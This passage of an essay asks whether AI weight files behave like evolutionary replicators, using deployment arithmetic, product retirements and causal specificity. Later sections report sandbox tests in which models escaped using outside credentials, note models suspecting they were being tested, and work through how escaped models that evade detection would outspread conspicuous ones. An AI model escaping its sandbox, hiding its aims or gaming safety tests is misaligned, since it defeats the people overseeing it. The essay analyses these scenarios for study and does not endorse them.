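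We can calculate how much W1's placement contributed to its lead of 35 instances. By the end of the year, an instance running W1 produces 0.8 more instances in chat than in coding, and one running W2 produces 0.7 more, for an average of 0.75. W1 started with 80 more instances in chat than W2 did, so its placement added 80 × 0.75, or 60 instances, to its lead. Its poorer performance reduced the lead by 25, the margin by which it would have lost with an even split.

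Taking the tally as a sign that W1 has better weights gets the cause backward and could also lead to bad predictions. If the growth rates in each setting stayed the same and no instance changed setting, W1 would pull further ahead at first, but W2 would overtake it in the twenty-fourth year because W2's few chat instances are growing faster than anything else. No real market would go on like this, since each file would have more than 1.5 billion instances by then. Still, the trend is visible in the figures for each setting and not in the overall growth of 1.92-fold for W1 and 1.57-fold for W2, which suggests that W1's lead will grow every year.

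The weights might partly explain the placement. If people put W1 in chat because it is friendlier, its weights helped it reach the faster-growing market, just as an animal may do well because it is good at finding food. If W1 is in chat only because its maker has a contract with a chat company, the weights don't explain the placement. The tally is the same either way. A company could find out by assigning the two files to settings at random, as companies do when comparing two versions of a website.

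### Is the setting part of the file's environment?

A defender of the weight-centered view can use Sterelny and Kitcher's reply about genes and treat the setting as part of the file's environment. W1 then has a fitness of 2.0 in one environment and 1.2 in another, W2 is fitter in both, and the paradox disappears.

This reply is good and describes the example better than the tally does. But it implies that one number attached to a file can't explain the file's success. To use it, we have to know how many instances of each file are in each setting and how they fare there. A population-level account that records the checkpoint behind each deployment already contains that information.

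We could also reverse the reply by treating the file as part of the deployment's environment and saying that coding deployments grow 1.2-fold with W1 and 1.5-fold with W2. The arithmetic would be the same, so it can't show that selection acts on the file rather than the deployment.

### The same weights in different products

Companies put the same weights into different settings. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both on November 9, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says they again share an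 underlying model.

Safeguards can affect work they weren't meant to block. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, cites Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 because of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

According to the same post, when Fable 5 came back in July after an export ban, users were sure that it had become less intelligent. The weights hadn't changed, but a classifier (a program that sorts requests) was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The users had noticed a real change in the deployment but misidentified its cause. The ban also had nothing to do with how Fable compared with its competitors. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives had taken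 earlier Fable and Mythos models off the market.

If Fable 5.2 attracts more users than 5.1 did, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase is due to its weights, because the price and the safeguards changed along with them. Anthropic says the new version is up to 30 percent faster and costs less, and Help Net Security reports that it blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early testing.

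### A model retired in one place and kept in another

OpenAI announced that subscribers would lose GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and its coding product Codex on October 14, 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. Developers could still use the model through the API, which lets their own programs send requests to it. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* listed it as active there on November 26, and in early December TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) said that it had no shutdown date yet.

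The shared name suggests, but doesn't prove, that ChatGPT and the API used the same checkpoint. If they did, the same file went out of use in some deployments and stayed in use in others, so no feature of the file can explain the difference.

The split between ChatGPT and the API may only be temporary. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and plans to shut down the remaining API versions in January 2027.

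A model's age can also count for more than its popularity. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI says it will generally retire models that are two generations old, to free computers for newer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol is due to leave ChatGPT on December 23, despite complaints from users who prefer it to its successors. Location can matter too. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, will leave ChatGPT Work and Codex on the same day, except for customers whose requests OpenAI processes in the United Arab Emirates.

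A model that stays in use may also stop having descendants. From January 6, 2027, OpenAI won't let customers start new training jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so a model could keep answering requests while customers make no new versions of it there.

Google has done the reverse and kept deployments running with different weights. From December 1, it sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A customer's program keeps its instructions and tools and continues to work, although its answers may change. All this business would count as lost to another model in a tally of weight files, but not in a tally of deployments.

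### What makes weights special as causes

Weights have a good claim to be special among the causes of a model's behavior, even though the discussion so far has gone against them. In 2010, the philosopher James Woodward used a radio to explain causal specificity. A cause is highly specific if many different states of the cause lead to many different states of the effect. A radio needs both its on-off switch and its tuning dial, but the switch determines only whether there is any sound, while different positions of the dial bring in different stations.

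A language model needs electricity to run, and every model stops in the same way without it. Weights affect what the model does when it runs, so different weights can make it speak another language, write better programs or make new mistakes.

Waters, who had sided with Sterelny and Kitcher, defended the importance of genes in 2007 with a related idea. He asked which causes account for the differences we actually find. A bacterium needs an enzyme to make RNA, but the enzyme is much the same each time. The RNA molecules differ because they come from different stretches of DNA.

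Whether weights explain a difference between models therefore depends on which models we compare. Weights can't explain why Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 score differently, because both have the same weights. They explain the differences between versions of Mythos much better. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. If the test conditions were the same for all three, the weights are the obvious place to look for the cause.

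Weights aren't the only specific cause, though. Instructions can vary as much as language can, and the same model writes quite differently if someone tells it to sound like a lawyer, a child or a pirate.

A more serious limitation is that specificity concerns only how weights affect behavior, while evolution also depends on what happens to a model that behaves that way. W2's weights made it grow faster in each setting, but W2 still ended the year behind. The best evidence that weights matter would therefore come from swapping one file for another in the same deployment and seeing what changed. How common each file has become is much weaker evidence.

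### Shared faults, shared ancestors and stored files

Weights can also explain why unrelated deployments fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 businesses use AI models, and any newly trained model has a one percent chance of having a certain serious fault. If every business uses a separately trained model, and the faults arise independently, about ten businesses will have the fault. If they all use the same file, there is a 99 percent chance that none will have it and a one percent chance that all will. The average is ten in both cases, but 1,000 failures at once are a realistic risk only with the shared file. Farmers who plant a single variety of cloned potato run the same kind of risk.

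Someone who investigated the 1,000 businesses one by one might see a remarkable coincidence, but knowing which weights each business used would explain it. Knowing exactly which file was running also helps. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 was on the fallback model that answers blocked requests, so anyone looking for the weakness in Fable's own weights would have been examining the wrong file.

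Ancestry can also explain why models are retired together when their performance can't. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same day as the base model they came from. When GPT-5 leaves the API on December 11, a law firm's fine-tuned version and a hospital's will be shut down too, however well they work.

A weight file can also outlast its maker's deployment. As TecAdmin points out, nobody can retire an open model that runs on your own server. If OpenAI stopped offering its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, people who had downloaded it could keep running it, fine-tuning it and sharing copies.

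Even closed models don't necessarily disappear when their developers shut them down. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, and says that some developers may be able to arrange access afterward. If the company keeps the weight file, a model with no running instances today may have thousands next month.

A list of checkpoints, with their copies and ancestors, would include this, but a list of deployments would leave out most of it. None of this depends on whether weight files are replicators. The 1,000 businesses would still share the fault if they all sent their requests to one server that held the only copy of the file.

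### When the replicator's point of view helps

Even if the replicator concept adds no new facts, it could lead to better questions. Dawkins encouraged biologists to ask what a gene does that leads to more copies of it, as though the gene were selfish and had a strategy. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that this way of talking is useful mainly when no intentional agent does the selecting.

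Boudry and Friederich use cocker spaniels as an example. People like floppy ears and soft fur, so they bred dogs that had them. We could also say that the dogs' genes trick breeders into copying them by producing irresistibly cute puppies. Boudry and Friederich don't think this is strictly wrong, but they find it gratuitous, because we can understand the breeding without imagining scheming genes.

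They take the same view of culture. It may help to look at a superstition or a catchy tune from the meme's point of view, because people pass such things on without much thought. It helps less when people deliberately shape their traditions. They argue that current AI systems are like the spaniels, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release.

But AI developers don't always choose so carefully. Someone may download a model just because a tutorial uses it, and the next person because it already has so many downloads. A file could become common this way without anyone judging it better than the alternatives, which is more like the spread of a catchy tune than like selective breeding.

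Careful selection can also produce something that nobody wanted. Rice farmers have long weeded their fields by hand. Barnyard grass that looked like rice was more likely to escape, and some of it now resembles rice closely enough to fool people. The farmers were intentional agents and did the selecting, but they were trying to get rid of the weed. To explain the resemblance, we have to ask what helped the weed leave seeds. Whether the selector is an intentional agent therefore seems less important than whether its aims explain the result.

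Developers who discard models that fail safety tests could have the same problem as the farmers, because models with faults that the tests miss will remain. Boudry and Friederich consider the related possibility that an AI system understands how people select models and hides its selfish aims. They answer that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain, and that it would involve natural selection only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers selecting effectively against it.

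The charge of circularity is fair when applied to a scheming AI, but not to anything like the weed, which had no aims to hide. The demand for a gradual build-up is harder to meet. The sandbox results show large changes across three versions of Mythos, but in the direction developers wanted. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the two models' behavior in real use harder to predict. The lower rate of escapes could be a real improvement, or it could partly reflect the models recognizing the tests. Neither possibility would show that selection among variants caused the change, since training could have caused it.

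### Copies that nobody controls

The replicator's point of view should be most useful if AI models start to spread without human control. Turtel predicts that selection among escaped models would favor stealth, self-preservation and cooperation with similar models. A simple calculation shows how stealthy models could become more common.

Suppose two weight files escape, and each has 100 copies. In a week, every copy of the first makes three more, but so conspicuously that security teams find and delete 80 percent of the 400, leaving 80. Every copy of the second makes only one more, and the teams delete 20 percent of the 200, leaving 160. The second file spreads while the first declines, even though the first copies itself faster. Nobody wanted a stealthy model, so we can explain this result by asking what helps a file leave more copies, but not by anyone's preferences.

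Behavior that looks like failure when we consider only a single instance can also make sense when we consider all the copies of its weight file. If one of ten escaped copies sets off an alarm, then shuts itself down before anyone can trace the other nine, that instance has no further success, but nine copies of its file survive. Dying bacteria that feed a chain of their own clones are a similar case.

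But if the programs always copy escaped files whole, we can reach both conclusions by counting the surviving copies of each checkpoint. The selfish-replicator view then helps us think of the right question, but we still answer it with the population-level account. Exact copying would also produce no new variants, as Hintze's work on self-copying models emphasizes. *The Selfish Machine* classifies most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection for this reason.

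Selection would not necessarily become blind if humans lost control of AI systems. Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems with enough understanding of their own situation might plan their own evolution. An escaped system could design several successors, test them and keep the one that best served its purposes. Its aims would then explain the outcome, as a breeder's tastes explain a spaniel's ears, and there would again be no need to describe the weights as selfish.

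### Which account answers which question?

| Question | Account that answers it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many copies of a file are there? | Files as replicators, or checkpoints | Both make the same count |
| Why did W1 finish ahead of W2? | Checkpoints and deployments together | W1 was mostly in the setting that grew faster |
| Why does Fable 5.1 score lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench? | Deployments | The weights are the same, but the safeguards differ |
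| Why do many businesses have the same fault at once? | Checkpoints | They depend on the same weights |
| Why do unrelated fine-tuned models shut down on the same day? | Checkpoints and their ancestry | They came from the same base model |
| Can a retired model come back? | Checkpoints | It can if somebody still has the file |
| Why might escaped models become stealthier? | Checkpoints, with the replicator's point of view as a guide | Stealthy files would leave more surviving copies |
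| Why did X's twelfth layer spread further than the rest of X? | Patterns as replicators | The other accounts follow only whole models |
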